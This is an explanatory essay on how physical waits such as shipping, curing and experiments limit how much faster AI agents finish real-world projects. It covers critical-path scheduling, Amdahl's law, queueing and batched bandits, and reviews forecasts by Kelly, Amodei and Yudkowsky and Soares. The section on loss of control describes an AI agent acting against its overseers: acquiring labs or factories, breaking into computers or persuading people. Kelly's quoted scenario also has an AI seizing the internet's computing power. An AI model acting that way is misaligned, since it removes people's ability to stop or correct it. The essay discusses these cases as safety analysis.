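# How Physical Processes Limit the Speed of AI Agents Outside Software

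## Agent speed, calendar time and the longest chain of steps

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, such as writing and running code, reading the results, looking things up and placing orders. On some kinds of desk work, the agents of 2026 are several times faster than a skilled person. But projects outside software also include steps that faster thinking by the agent does not speed up, such as growing cells, waiting for concrete to set and shipping cargo across an ocean.

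A month of human desk work is 168 hours, at 21 working days of eight hours each. An agent fifty times as fast as a person would finish it in under three and a half hours. If the next step needs a machined bracket that takes nine days to arrive, the project then waits nine days. People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how much the wait matters. Some hold that physical waiting sets the pace of any real project, some that better reasoning avoids much of it, and some that robots and automated industry can shorten it.

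### Speed, difficulty and the calendar

*Serial speed* is how fast one agent works through a chain of mental steps, each dependent on the one before, relative to a skilled person. A thousand copies of an agent can read a thousand papers at once, but they cannot write the tenth step of a derivation until the ninth is done. *Wall-clock time* is the calendar time from the start of a project to its end. The *task horizon* is the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it.

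An agent's task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it takes to complete them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times contracted professionals on software tasks, fits a curve for an agent's chance of success against the human time, and reports the human time at which that chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. Horizons have grown very quickly, but this growth doesn't require agents to think any faster. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of what coding agents do to the economics of software, extrapolates that agents would reach even odds on tasks that take a human a work-week around December 2026, though METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

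On speed itself, METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because agents take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and need to look up less. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on the same work. Nine models had to explain how two small programs worked from their machine code, which security analysts call reverse engineering. Human analysts had already done both tasks in an earlier study, with the same kind of tools. The best agents understood the programs about as well as the best people, and Doria and colleagues credit them with an "enormous advantage of speed". Two small programs are a small sample, but neither the agents nor the people were allowed to run them, so the work was almost entirely reading and thinking. That makes this a fairly clean comparison of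 serial speed.

A speed advantage of this kind combines quicker steps with fewer steps, which is appropriate for estimating calendar time. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a project that forecasts AI progress, uses the same convention. Its hypothetical coders at thirty times human speed finish tasks in a thirtieth of the time, whether or not they "think" thirty times faster. For people working with agents, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13 among seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026, based on a language model's guesses at how long each job would have taken unaided. The examples below assume a factor of fifty, well beyond the several-fold advantage that METR describes for agents working alone.

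### The longest chain

Planners have used the *critical path method* since the late 1950s to work out how long a project must take. They list the tasks, how long each takes, and which tasks must finish before it can start. A task can start once the last of the tasks it depends on has finished. Planners work forward through the list to find the earliest the whole project can finish, then trace back from the end to find the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Every other task has some *slack*, the number of days it can slip without delaying the project's finish.

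Suppose a team wants to test a motor. Writing the control software takes a person 15 days. Meanwhile, the motor takes nine days to arrive and one day to mount. The trial needs both and lasts two days, so the project takes 17 days. The software is on the critical path, and the motor has five days of slack. If an agent writes the software fifty times faster, in about seven hours, the critical path moves to the motor and the project takes 12 days. The fifty-fold speedup saves five days, and speeding up the software further would save nothing. A two-day delay in the motor's delivery, which would have been harmless before, would now delay the whole project by two days.

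*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), a paper on AI agents in chip design, describes the same effect. Generating designs faster may not reduce the elapsed time at all if the designs were already waiting for a mandatory review or a slot on a tool.

### A ceiling on the speed-up

The simplest case is a project in which every step waits for the one before. Let *C* be the days of thinking it takes a person, *P* the days of physical work and waiting, and *s* the agent's serial speed. A person needs *C* + *P* days. An agent needs *C*/*s* + *P*, so

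speed-up = (*C* + *P*) / (*C*/*s* + *P*).

As *s* grows, *C*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of (*C* + *P*)/*P*, which is 1 + *C*/*P*. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Engineers usually write it with *f*, the share of the original time that speeds up, which gives a limit of 1/(1 − *f*). Wang considers a chip project that spends a fifth of its time generating the design. Making that step twenty times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.235, and making it infinitely fast raises the factor to 1.25.

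Amdahl's law already limits agents' speed inside software. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long computer tasks. Depending on the model, agents spent between 48 and 76% of each run waiting for the model to produce its next step, and the rest interacting with the environment. If the models answered instantly and nothing else changed, the law would limit the speedup to about 1.9 times for the lowest of those shares and 4.2 times for the highest.

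An illustrative circuit-board project takes two *rounds*, where a round is one cycle of designing a prototype, making it and reading the result. Each round has 12 days of design and analysis and 10 days of making, shipping and testing, so *C* is 24 and *P* is 20.

| Serial speed | Thinking (days) | Physical steps (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a person) | 24 | 20 | 44 | 1 |
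| 7 | 3.4 | 20 | 23.4 | 1.88 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 20.0 | 2.20 |

The overall speedup cannot exceed 1 + 24/20, or 2.2. An agent seven times as fast as a person, a generous reading of METR's "several times", would already get most of that gain. Going from seven to fifty saves three more days, and going from fifty to a thousand saves about eleven hours. At that point, shortening the physical work saves much more time. Halving the physical days cuts the person's total from 44 days to 34, and that of an agent fifty times as fast from 20.5 to 10.5. Eliminating one of the two rounds would help the agent about as much.

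The formula assumes that thinking and physical work don't overlap. If a person drafts the second board while the factory makes the first, some of the thinking already happens during the wait, so a faster thinker saves less time. If all the thinking could run alongside all the physical work, the person would need 24 days and the agent 20, and the ceiling would drop from 2.2 to 1.2. The formula also assumes that the project stays the same size, but extra speed can go into doing more in the same time. This standard counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law, is mentioned in Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to human work with AI. During one ten-day wait, an agent at fifty times human speed could do as much analysis of the board it is waiting for as a person does in 500 days.

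Real projects also have more than two kinds of step, and each improves at its own rate. Wang divides a chip project into five stages and uses invented numbers for each stage's share of the original time and its future speed-up. In the most optimistic version, design becomes eight times faster, checking the design four times faster, and fabrication only 10% faster. The whole project then takes half as long, and fabrication's share of the schedule rises from a fifth to more than a third.

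### Where the physical days come from

So far *P* has been a single number, but anyone who hopes to reduce it needs to know what it consists of. Some of it comes from the physics of the method. A slow-curing epoxy, for example, needs a day to harden. The *physical minimum* of a step is the shortest time it can take by a given method when nothing waits for people, machines or materials. A different method can have a very different minimum. Some adhesives harden in seconds under ultraviolet light, so an agent that thinks of using one saves a day, though no amount of thinking makes the epoxy harden faster. Similarly, an aircraft crosses the Pacific in half a day, while a container ship takes weeks.

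The goal itself can also take time. Finding out whether a treatment still works after three months takes three months, and adding patients makes the answer more certain but doesn't bring it forward. An agent can change the question, for instance by measuring an early sign that usually predicts the later effect, but the conclusion is then only as good as the prediction. Liang gives the example of an agent that designs a perfect drug in seconds and still faces years of clinical trials. Part of that time is needed to observe the drug's effects, but part goes to tasks such as finding patients.

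The rest of the time comes from working practices, namely queues, setup and shifts. A job that needs two hours on a machine can easily take a week to come back, because other jobs are ahead of it, the operator has to refit the machine first, and the shop shuts at night. Buyers see only the *lead time*, the time from order to delivery, which combines these delays with production and transport. Digital work has similar delays. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs behind one of its measurements should take about a day, but with restarts, repairs and human checking, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

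Separating the physical minimum from customary practice changes the ceiling on the agent's speedup. Suppose that only four of the ten physical days in each round of the circuit-board project are physically necessary and the other six are due to practice. Without those six, the agent's limit falls from 20 days to eight, which is 5.5 times as fast as the person's original 44. Some of that gain has nothing to do with AI, since a person with equally fast service would finish in 32 days. The agent could be at most four times as fast as that person. A physical wait is therefore weak evidence of a hard limit until someone has worked out how much of it is time spent in a queue.

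### Latency and throughput

*Latency* is how long one item takes from start to finish. *Throughput* is how many items are finished per day. If a production line completes 500 circuit boards a day and each board takes six days to make, adding a second identical line doubles the throughput, but each board still takes six days. Claims about faster industry often concern throughput. Wang cites an industry analysis that links AI to 3 to 5% more output from chip-making equipment in selected uses, but notes that such a gain doesn't necessarily mean any particular chip will be delivered sooner.

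The speed of a project done in rounds depends mainly on latency, because nobody can design the second board properly until the first comes back. Throughput determines how many variants fit into each round, but it also affects latency through queues. In the simplest textbook model, where jobs arrive at random at a single machine, the average time a job spends there is its working time divided by the fraction of time the machine is idle. A one-hour job takes an average of two hours at a machine that is busy half the time, ten hours at 90%, and 20 hours at 95%. Extra capacity can therefore shorten latency a great deal when most of it is time spent in a queue, but hardly at all when most of it is the time a chemical reaction takes.

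Fast agents can also lengthen the queue by producing designs faster than machines and people can test them. Wang warns that the number of accepted designs may then fall even as agents propose more. An agent that can generate designs easily but has only one busy test bench would do better to submit fewer of them.

### Elapsed time and loss of control

Safety researchers study these limits because they are concerned about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop or correct it. An agent that tried to acquire its own laboratories, factories or power plants would have to wait at least as long as the critical path of building them, which would give other people time to notice the orders, the deliveries and the building site. This delay protects people only if the agent needs something new built, not if it breaks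 into existing computers or persuades people to act for it. The agent could also keep thinking while it waited. At fifty times human speed, it could do nearly three years' worth of thinking in the 20 physical days of the circuit-board project. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, to which a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet (quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds*, 2024). Such a mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book.

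## The view that physical waiting sets the pace

An AI agent has to learn some things by experiment, and an experiment on cells or animals takes as long as their biology requires, however fast the agent thinks. People who believe that physical waiting sets the pace of progress start from this fact, but their conclusions differ greatly in strength. In the strong form, AI that is smarter than people brings no sudden change at all. In the moderate form, it fits a century of progress in biology into about a decade, but not into a year.

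### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, set out the strong form in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. His target was the Singularity, the idea that machines smarter than people will improve themselves and then quickly solve every technical problem. Kelly accepts that such machines are possible. He objects that believers in the Singularity confuse intelligence with work, and he gives the name "thinkism" to the belief that thinking alone solves problems. His argument has four premises:

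1. Curing cancer, stopping ageing or building a working fusion reactor requires knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. That knowledge requires new data. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading the existing papers and thinking about them, however intelligent they were.
3. Most experiments on living things take calendar time, which Kelly puts at years, months "or at least days". More intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism.
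4. Simulations don't avoid the wait. A simulated cell can run fast, but somebody has to check it against real cells, at the pace of the real cells.

Kelly concludes that there will be no instant discoveries "the minute, hour, day or year" a smarter-than-human AI appears. He hopes AI will speed up science significantly, but tells his readers not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes.

Kelly's premises support the claim that discoveries won't be instant, but they don't show that discoveries will take a lifetime. Fifty experiments in a row take about eight months if each lasts five days, and a century if each lasts two years. Kelly doesn't say how many experiments are needed, except that immortality would take "many generations" of them, and he gives their length as anywhere from days to years, so his argument is compatible with a delay of months or of generations.

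Even in the scenario Kelly attacks, the longest step is waiting for a delivery. In the version he quotes, an AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, spends a few more hours learning to design artificial proteins, and emails rush orders to laboratories that can make them. Two days later, a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced devices. The story is so fast because an untested design works the first time, so only one round is needed. Twenty rounds of two days each would take 40 days, and adding a two-week test on cells to each round would bring the total to more than ten months.

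### The 2013 reply

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, challenges the second premise with examples from history. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. People had lenses for about two thousand years before anyone built a telescope. In cases like these, people lacked an idea, and a better thinker might have supplied it centuries earlier. The examples show that data isn't always what is scarce, but not how often this is true, because a list of missed chances leaves out the questions that clever people thought about for years and couldn't settle without an experiment.

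The reply disputes the third premise by listing four ways to speed up experimentation: run each experiment faster, get more out of each one, run many at once, and choose better ones. Its main example of running many at once is a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds together, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. If each test takes a week, the robot finishes in one week what would take almost 30 years one test at a time. However, this only helps when researchers can list the tests in advance, not when the choice of each compound depends on the result for the previous one.

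The reply's best example of a faster experiment is a smaller one. Instead of dropping weights off the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a scientist could drop a tiny grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber. A fall from the top of the tower, about 56 metres, takes 3.4 seconds, and a fall of one millimetre takes about 0.014 seconds, so the smaller experiment is roughly 240 times as fast. Heat and dissolved chemicals also spread across a small space much sooner than across a large one, because they have less distance to cover, but a cell doesn't divide any sooner in a smaller container. The reply suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, but somebody would have to check such a model against real cells.

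The reply makes its strongest point about Kelly's fourth premise. It concedes that models need physical experiments to verify them, but adds that a verified model can then run at millions of times the speed of the real thing. Each model needs the slow check only once, as long as the questions put to it stay within the range that somebody has checked. A reader commenting on Kelly's repost of *Thinkism* makes a similar point about digital twins, which are detailed software copies of physical systems. The reader writes that with a good enough twin, experimenting on the model "IS the thinking".

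The premise also matters much more for some subjects than for others. It holds for a prediction about six months of tumour growth, but atoms usually move faster than a computer can simulate them. The reply mentions huge computers that could simulate only a few microseconds of the behaviour of a few hundred atoms, so computing is the slow part in that case.

The reply also cites the Second World War, when it estimates that innovation ran three to four times as fast as before, even though cells and metals behaved the same as in peacetime. It acknowledges that this factor is subjective, and engineers already had working radar before the war. Still, the case suggests that money, people and urgency can speed up research considerably before physical processes become the limit.

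### Amodei's tenfold estimate

The best-known moderate version of this view comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines "powerful AI" as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory equipment and tell people which experiments to run. He rejects both the view that such a system would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little because real-world data and social factors already set the pace.

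Amodei borrows an idea from economics to argue that extra intelligence helps less once something else is scarce. An air force needs both planes and pilots, for example, and hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of complex systems, what people and their laws allow, and what physics allows.

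According to Amodei, the speed of the outside world limits how quickly experiments can run. He writes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months or more, and experiments on people often take years. Many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. A large project such as curing a cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. He adds that some limits loosen over time. For example, researchers may find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they used to learn from live animals.

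Amodei estimates that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He bases this on how major discoveries happen. He thinks that there is about one a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that together they drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Scientists could also have made many of them years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it for general gene editing. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

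These reasons suggest that better thinking would help a lot, but we learn little from them about how long the experiments take, and Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess. He cites waiting to explain why he doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up. He argues that a century of progress in one year would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Experiments and hardware design have a "latency", he writes, and researchers must repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

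Amodei doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast per year. The two positions are consistent only if he means a minimum delay rather than a maximum rate. On that reading, nothing important arrives in the first year or so because the experiments aren't finished, but a great deal can arrive at once after that.

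That in turn requires the longest chain of dependent discoveries to grow much more slowly than the total number of discoveries. This is plausible for a few decades of biology but much less so for a thousand years, because the later discoveries would probably need tools and knowledge that only the earlier ones could supply. If ten times as much progress required a chain ten times as long, the wait would also be ten times as long, and a thousand years of progress would take 50 to 100 years. Amodei himself calls the idea "perhaps absurd-sounding".

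Some results take a long time to confirm, even when few steps lead up to them. Amodei predicts a doubling of the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he considers, but he notes that people might not yet know they had achieved it, because nobody would have lived long enough to prove it.

### What Amodei wrote in 2026

Amodei's 2026 essays mostly keep to this position. In January, he repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, including the warning that such AI may be limited by how quickly the physical world responds, and again described a century of progress compressed into a decade. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the economy might grow by 10 to 20% a year but not by 300%, and that a revolution in robotics might take "another year or two" after powerful AI arrives.

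By June, Amodei was more optimistic about the waiting itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many slow experiments in drug testing, for example by predicting whether a compound is toxic instead of testing it on several animal species. Each replacement removes a wait from the chain, so it could shorten the minimum delay. His main worry there is the approval process.

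In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". His 2024 forecast had counted from the arrival of powerful AI, which in June 2026 he still thought was likely a year or two away. Counting from September instead moves the forecast a year or two earlier. But he made the remark in passing in an essay about slowing AI development, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his estimate of how long experiments take.

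Some of the delay that laboratories now want to reduce isn't physical. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes agents working on analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch research projects into years. Fast agents can shorten these tasks even if cells grow no faster.

The lag between discovery and proof also makes it hard to tell how much AI has sped things up so far. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* criticises people who cited a cancer vaccine as evidence that AI now discovers such vaccines. The vaccine's first human trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and followed years of development.

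### A slower forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much more gradual change than Amodei does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the outside world limits how fast people can turn advances in AI into working applications. Most of their argument is about how slowly organisations change, but part of it is about physical limits. Developers of self-driving cars had to gather experience on real roads, and they could expand only gradually for safety reasons. When factories switched from steam to electricity, the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric motors.

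The driving example combines two kinds of delay. The first comes from needing a lot of data, which a bigger fleet can collect sooner. At 30 miles an hour, one car driving day and night needs almost four years to cover a million miles, and a thousand cars need about 33 hours. The second comes from working in rounds, since engineers have to find a fault, correct it and then test the corrected car. A bigger fleet helps them find the fault earlier but doesn't remove the need for another round.

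### Amdahl's law and the compressed century

Liang derives Amodei's figure from Amdahl's law. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and AI makes it almost instant, but the other 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, the law caps the overall speed-up at 1/0.1, or tenfold. Biology that would have taken 50 to 100 years then takes five to ten.

The match with Amodei's estimate is less impressive than it looks, because Liang assumes the 10% rather than measuring it. With 5%, the law would have given a twentyfold speedup, and with 20%, a fivefold one. The two also disagree about what the slow part is. Amodei attributes the delay to experiments and hardware, but Liang's slow part is entirely thinking. Liang's model leaves out laboratory work and other physical waiting, which would add to the total time. If that waiting took another 10% of the original time and couldn't be shortened,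 the cap would fall from tenfold to fivefold.

A bigger problem with applying this calculation to fast agents is that making each agent faster shortens a chain of insights, even though adding more agents doesn't. Liang accepts this, writing that a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a human researcher could get through a year of such insights in a few days. At that speed, the ten years of insight in the compressed century would take about five weeks. If the century still took five to ten years, something other than thinking would have to account for nearly all of that time. Amodei's explanation, the latency of experiments, is therefore the better one for agents with high serial speed.

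### How many rounds fit into a year

Amodei and people who expect faster progress ultimately disagree about how long each round takes and how many rounds must happen one after another. The table assumes that the thinking between rounds takes no time.

| Duration of one round | Rounds in one year | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 521 |
| One month | 12 | 120 |
| Three months | 4 | 40 |
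| One year | 1 | 10 |

If the decisive experiments are on animals and take three months each, a century of progress in one year is possible only if no project needs more than four in a row, each depending on the last. Ten years would allow 40. If week-long tests on cells can replace the animal experiments, one year has room for 52 rounds. Neither Kelly nor Amodei counts the rounds in an actual project. Their arguments show that there is a minimum delay, but not whether it is closer to a month or a decade. Finding that out requires measuring how long the steps take, such as how long cells need to grow and how long a laboratory then leaves them waiting.

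The number of rounds also depends on how much new knowledge the task requires. Kelly's first two premises are about knowledge that nobody has, so they don't apply to an agent building a standard warehouse or ordering a familiar type of circuit board. Such an agent may need only one round, and it waits only while things are made, moved and assembled. Liang makes a similar distinction about safety, arguing that new capabilities would come slowly and with warning signs, but that an AI could exploit existing knowledge, including knowledge of dangerous biology, without making any discoveries.

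Running attempts in parallel can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose each attempt at a step takes three months and has a one-in-five chance of working. Trying one approach after another takes five attempts on average, or 15 months. Trying ten different approaches at once gives an 89% chance that at least one works within three months, if their chances of success are independent. A person could do this too, but would have to think of ten good approaches and supervise them all, which an agent with thousands of copies can do easily.

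A long wait for one project doesn't limit throughput either, because many projects can run at once. A thousand projects of 20 three-month rounds each, started together, would all finish after five years. Someone waiting for one particular cure gains nothing from the other 999 projects, but medicine as a whole would advance greatly. However, the thousand projects need a thousand sets of equipment, animals and laboratory space, so the time to build more laboratories becomes part of the wait.

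## The view that better reasoning needs fewer experiments

The minimum duration of a research project is roughly the number of rounds of experiments multiplied by the length of each round. Amodei thinks researchers must repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a good enough reasoner could reduce both the number of rounds and their length. They argue this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

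They concede that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times as fast as people wouldn't produce technology a thousand times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, and they illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car doesn't shorten the hour in the shop. But they think this comparison is too pessimistic, because more thinking can make some experiments unnecessary.

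The right balance between analysis and testing depends on how long each takes. Suppose a human engineer could settle a question with either a one-week test or a month of analysis. The engineer would run the test, but an agent that works fifty times as fast would finish the analysis in an afternoon, so it should analyse first.

### Ways to wait less

Some tests are unnecessary because old observations already contain the answer, and going back to them takes an agent only thinking time. But if two theories agree about every observation made so far, thinking about those observations can't show which theory is right, so somebody has to make a new observation.

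A reasoner can also look for a quicker test that is about as reliable. Engineers who want to know whether a plastic part will last five years often heat it, because chemical ageing speeds up with temperature. By a common rule of thumb, the rate of ageing doubles with every 10 °C rise, so a part kept 50 °C above its normal temperature ages 32 times as fast, and the test takes about eight weeks. The rule can mislead, because heat may warp a part that would not have failed in normal use.

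Many quick, unreliable tests can sometimes replace one slow, reliable test. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent. If all 25 share the same flaw, such as using the wrong kind of cell, the majority result is no better than a single test.

Combining tests can save even more, although the results are harder to interpret. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. A technician numbers the samples from 0 to 999 and writes each number as ten binary digits. The technician then mixes ten pools, the first containing a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The contaminated sample's number has a 1 for each pool that tests positive and a 0 for each that tests negative. This takes ten tests in one round,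 while testing samples individually could take 999. The method fails if several samples are contaminated or if mixing dilutes the contamination too much.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building faster apparatus. One of their examples is a bacterium with the genes to make every drug on an agent's list, so the agent needs to order only one thing from a laboratory. Another is a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so the agent doesn't have to wait for people to carry out its instructions. Both are speculative, and developing them would also take rounds of experiments. Apparatus that takes 60 days to develop and cuts each later round from ten days to two saves time only if the project has at least eight more rounds.

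Finally, an agent can skip a test by designing something that works whichever of its ten best guesses about the result is correct. The design will probably cost more, and it may fail if all ten guesses are wrong.

### What their examples show

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a case where people kept finding and removing the slowest step. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that better tools can greatly speed up a project. But the fast stretch came after about 11 years of slower work, and the whole project took only 13% less time than planned. Reading DNA is also unusually easy to do in parallel, because many machines can read different pieces at once.

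General relativity is their example of learning more from existing data. They write that scientists took eight years to test Einstein's theory on new data, by photographing stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919, but that this wait didn't hold up science. Careful thinkers, they argue, could already tell that the theory was right because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. The eight-year figure is correct only if counted from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the sun would bend starlight. He doubled that prediction when he finished the theory in 1915, without any new eclipse data. An earlier version of the theory had given less than half of the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, so scientists could use the old measurements to choose the right version without waiting for an eclipse.

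The same method also failed in the case of Mercury. In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there must be another planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. In 1859, he likewise proposed an unseen planet near the sun to explain Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier was an excellent reasoner and had accurate data, but only new observations could show which of the two planets existed.

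Yudkowsky and Soares add that a fast civilisation could have tested relativity sooner, for instance by comparing clocks on satellites, which takes less than a day for anyone who already has spaceflight. Nobody had spaceflight in 1919, and a quick test often depends on equipment that others spent years developing.

They also use satellite clocks as an example of preparing for two outcomes. They write that engineers gave the first GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. NTS-2, a test satellite launched in 1977, had a relativity correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. The engineers ran the clock without the correction for about 20 days, found that Einstein was right, and switched it on. Because they had prepared for both outcomes, they didn't need a second launch, but they still had to make the measurement.

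Software engineers release imperfect programs and repair them later, because changes are quick and cheap. Engineers who build space probes can't do this, because each trial takes a lot of time and money. They spend much longer on the design and include general-purpose instruments that can run experiments nobody had thought of before the launch. This supports the claim that thinking can replace trials. For an agent that thinks very fast, nearly every physical trial is slow compared with thinking, so it would probably work more like a probe engineer than a software engineer.

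### How many rounds a search needs

Simple arithmetic shows how far parallel tests can reduce the number of rounds. Suppose a food company wants to find the lowest dose of a preservative that keeps a sauce safe for three months. It has 1,000 possible doses, and if one works, every stronger dose works too. With one test per round, the company tests the middle dose, rules out half of the doses, and repeats with the rest.

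Spacing *k* tests evenly through the list in each round divides it into *k* + 1 parts, and the results show which part contains the answer. Each round therefore divides the number of remaining options by *k* + 1, so narrowing *N* options to one takes about log *N* / log(*k* + 1) rounds, rounded up.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Most tests needed in total | Duration at three months per round |
|---|---|---|---|
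| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 months |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 months |
| 99 | 2 | 108 | 6 months |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 3 months |

The first few extra tests save the most time. Going from one test per round to nine saves 21 months and uses at most 17 more tests. Going from 99 to 999 saves three months and uses 891 more tests. Extra tests can't shorten the work to less than three months, because the sauce has to stand that long.

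Better reasoning helps by ruling out candidates before testing. If a chemist uses theory to narrow 1,000 possible doses to 100, nine tests per round find the right dose in two rounds instead of three, and 99 tests find it in one. The search is this short only because doses have an order, so one test can rule out many of them. If the candidates are 1,000 unrelated compounds, of which one works, a failed test rules out only the compound tested. Nine tests per round could then take 111 rounds, unless the chemist can test mixtures.

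### Learning from a few large batches

Each test in the sauce example gives a clear answer, but the results of most experiments are partly due to chance. Statisticians study this situation through *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and has to find the best one while losing as little as possible. A doctor choosing between two treatments for many patients has the same problem.

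In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied how much a doctor loses by learning in only a few steps. In their scheme, the doctor treats patients in batches and sees the results of a batch only when it ends. The doctor gives one treatment to half of the first batch and a second treatment to the other half. If a statistical test then shows that one treatment is clearly better, all later patients get it. Otherwise the doctor splits the next, larger batch in the same way. If there is still no clear winner before the last batch, the doctor gives that batch the treatment with the better average result so far.

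The measure of loss is *regret*, the total benefit patients miss because some get the worse treatment. If the doctor can learn from each patient before treating the next, the worst-case regret for *T* patients grows roughly as the square root of *T*. If the doctor treats patients in *M* batches and learns only between batches, it grows roughly as *T* to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)). For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is 464 with two batches, 193 with three, 136 with four and 116 with five. Learning from every patient in turn lowers it to 100, but requires 10,000 consecutive waits for results.

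The number of batches needed to match fully sequential learning grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of patients, *T*, so 10,000 patients need about four batches and a billion need about five. Gao, Han and colleagues proved in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) that this also holds for more than two options, and that choosing the size of each batch after seeing earlier results hardly helps. In their simulations with three options and 50,000 trials, learning in four batches performed nearly as well as a standard algorithm that learned after every trial.

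These savings matter most when results are slow to arrive. Perchet and colleagues consider a study that checks patients six months after treatment. It would take a year and a half with their batches, but 28 years with UCB2, a well-known algorithm that might need 56 batches. The comparison explains why a few rounds can be enough, but it doesn't show how to shorten ordinary clinical trials, which already have only a few phases.

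A learner needs more batches to meet a stricter standard, which is to do nearly as well as a sequential learner whatever the difference between the treatments. This is hard when one treatment is much better, because a sequential learner notices early and harms very few patients. The number of batches needed is proportional to the logarithm of *T*, the number of trials, according to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019). For 50,000 trials the logarithm is about 11, so the number of batches is still small.

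These results are mathematical proofs, so their relevance to a real project depends on whether their assumptions fit it. They assume that the learner can list the options at the start, that each option's average result stays the same, that extreme results are rare, and that a batch can be as large as the plan requires. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) found that the number of batches needed differs sharply between kinds of bandit problem. For research, the most restrictive assumption is that the options can be listed at the start, because a bandit algorithm finds the best of several existing treatments and doesn't produce new ones.

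### When the next test depends on the last

Researchers often can't say what the next experiment should be until they have seen the result of the previous one. With enough equipment, an agent could instead run every experiment it might need in advance. If each experiment has ten possible results and each result calls for a different next experiment, covering three rounds this way takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments, and covering six rounds takes 111,111.

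Good predictions make a chain of experiments much faster. An agent can guess each result, start the whole chain at once on the assumption that its guesses are right, and restart from the first wrong guess. Take a project of 20 three-month rounds, which takes five years when done in order. If the agent guesses each result correctly 90% of the time, it needs 2.9 rounds on average, or about nine months. If it is right half of the time, it needs 10.5 rounds on average, or more than two and a half years. The number of rounds a project needs therefore depends on how well the researcher can predict results. However, researchers tend to run experiments when they can't predict the result.

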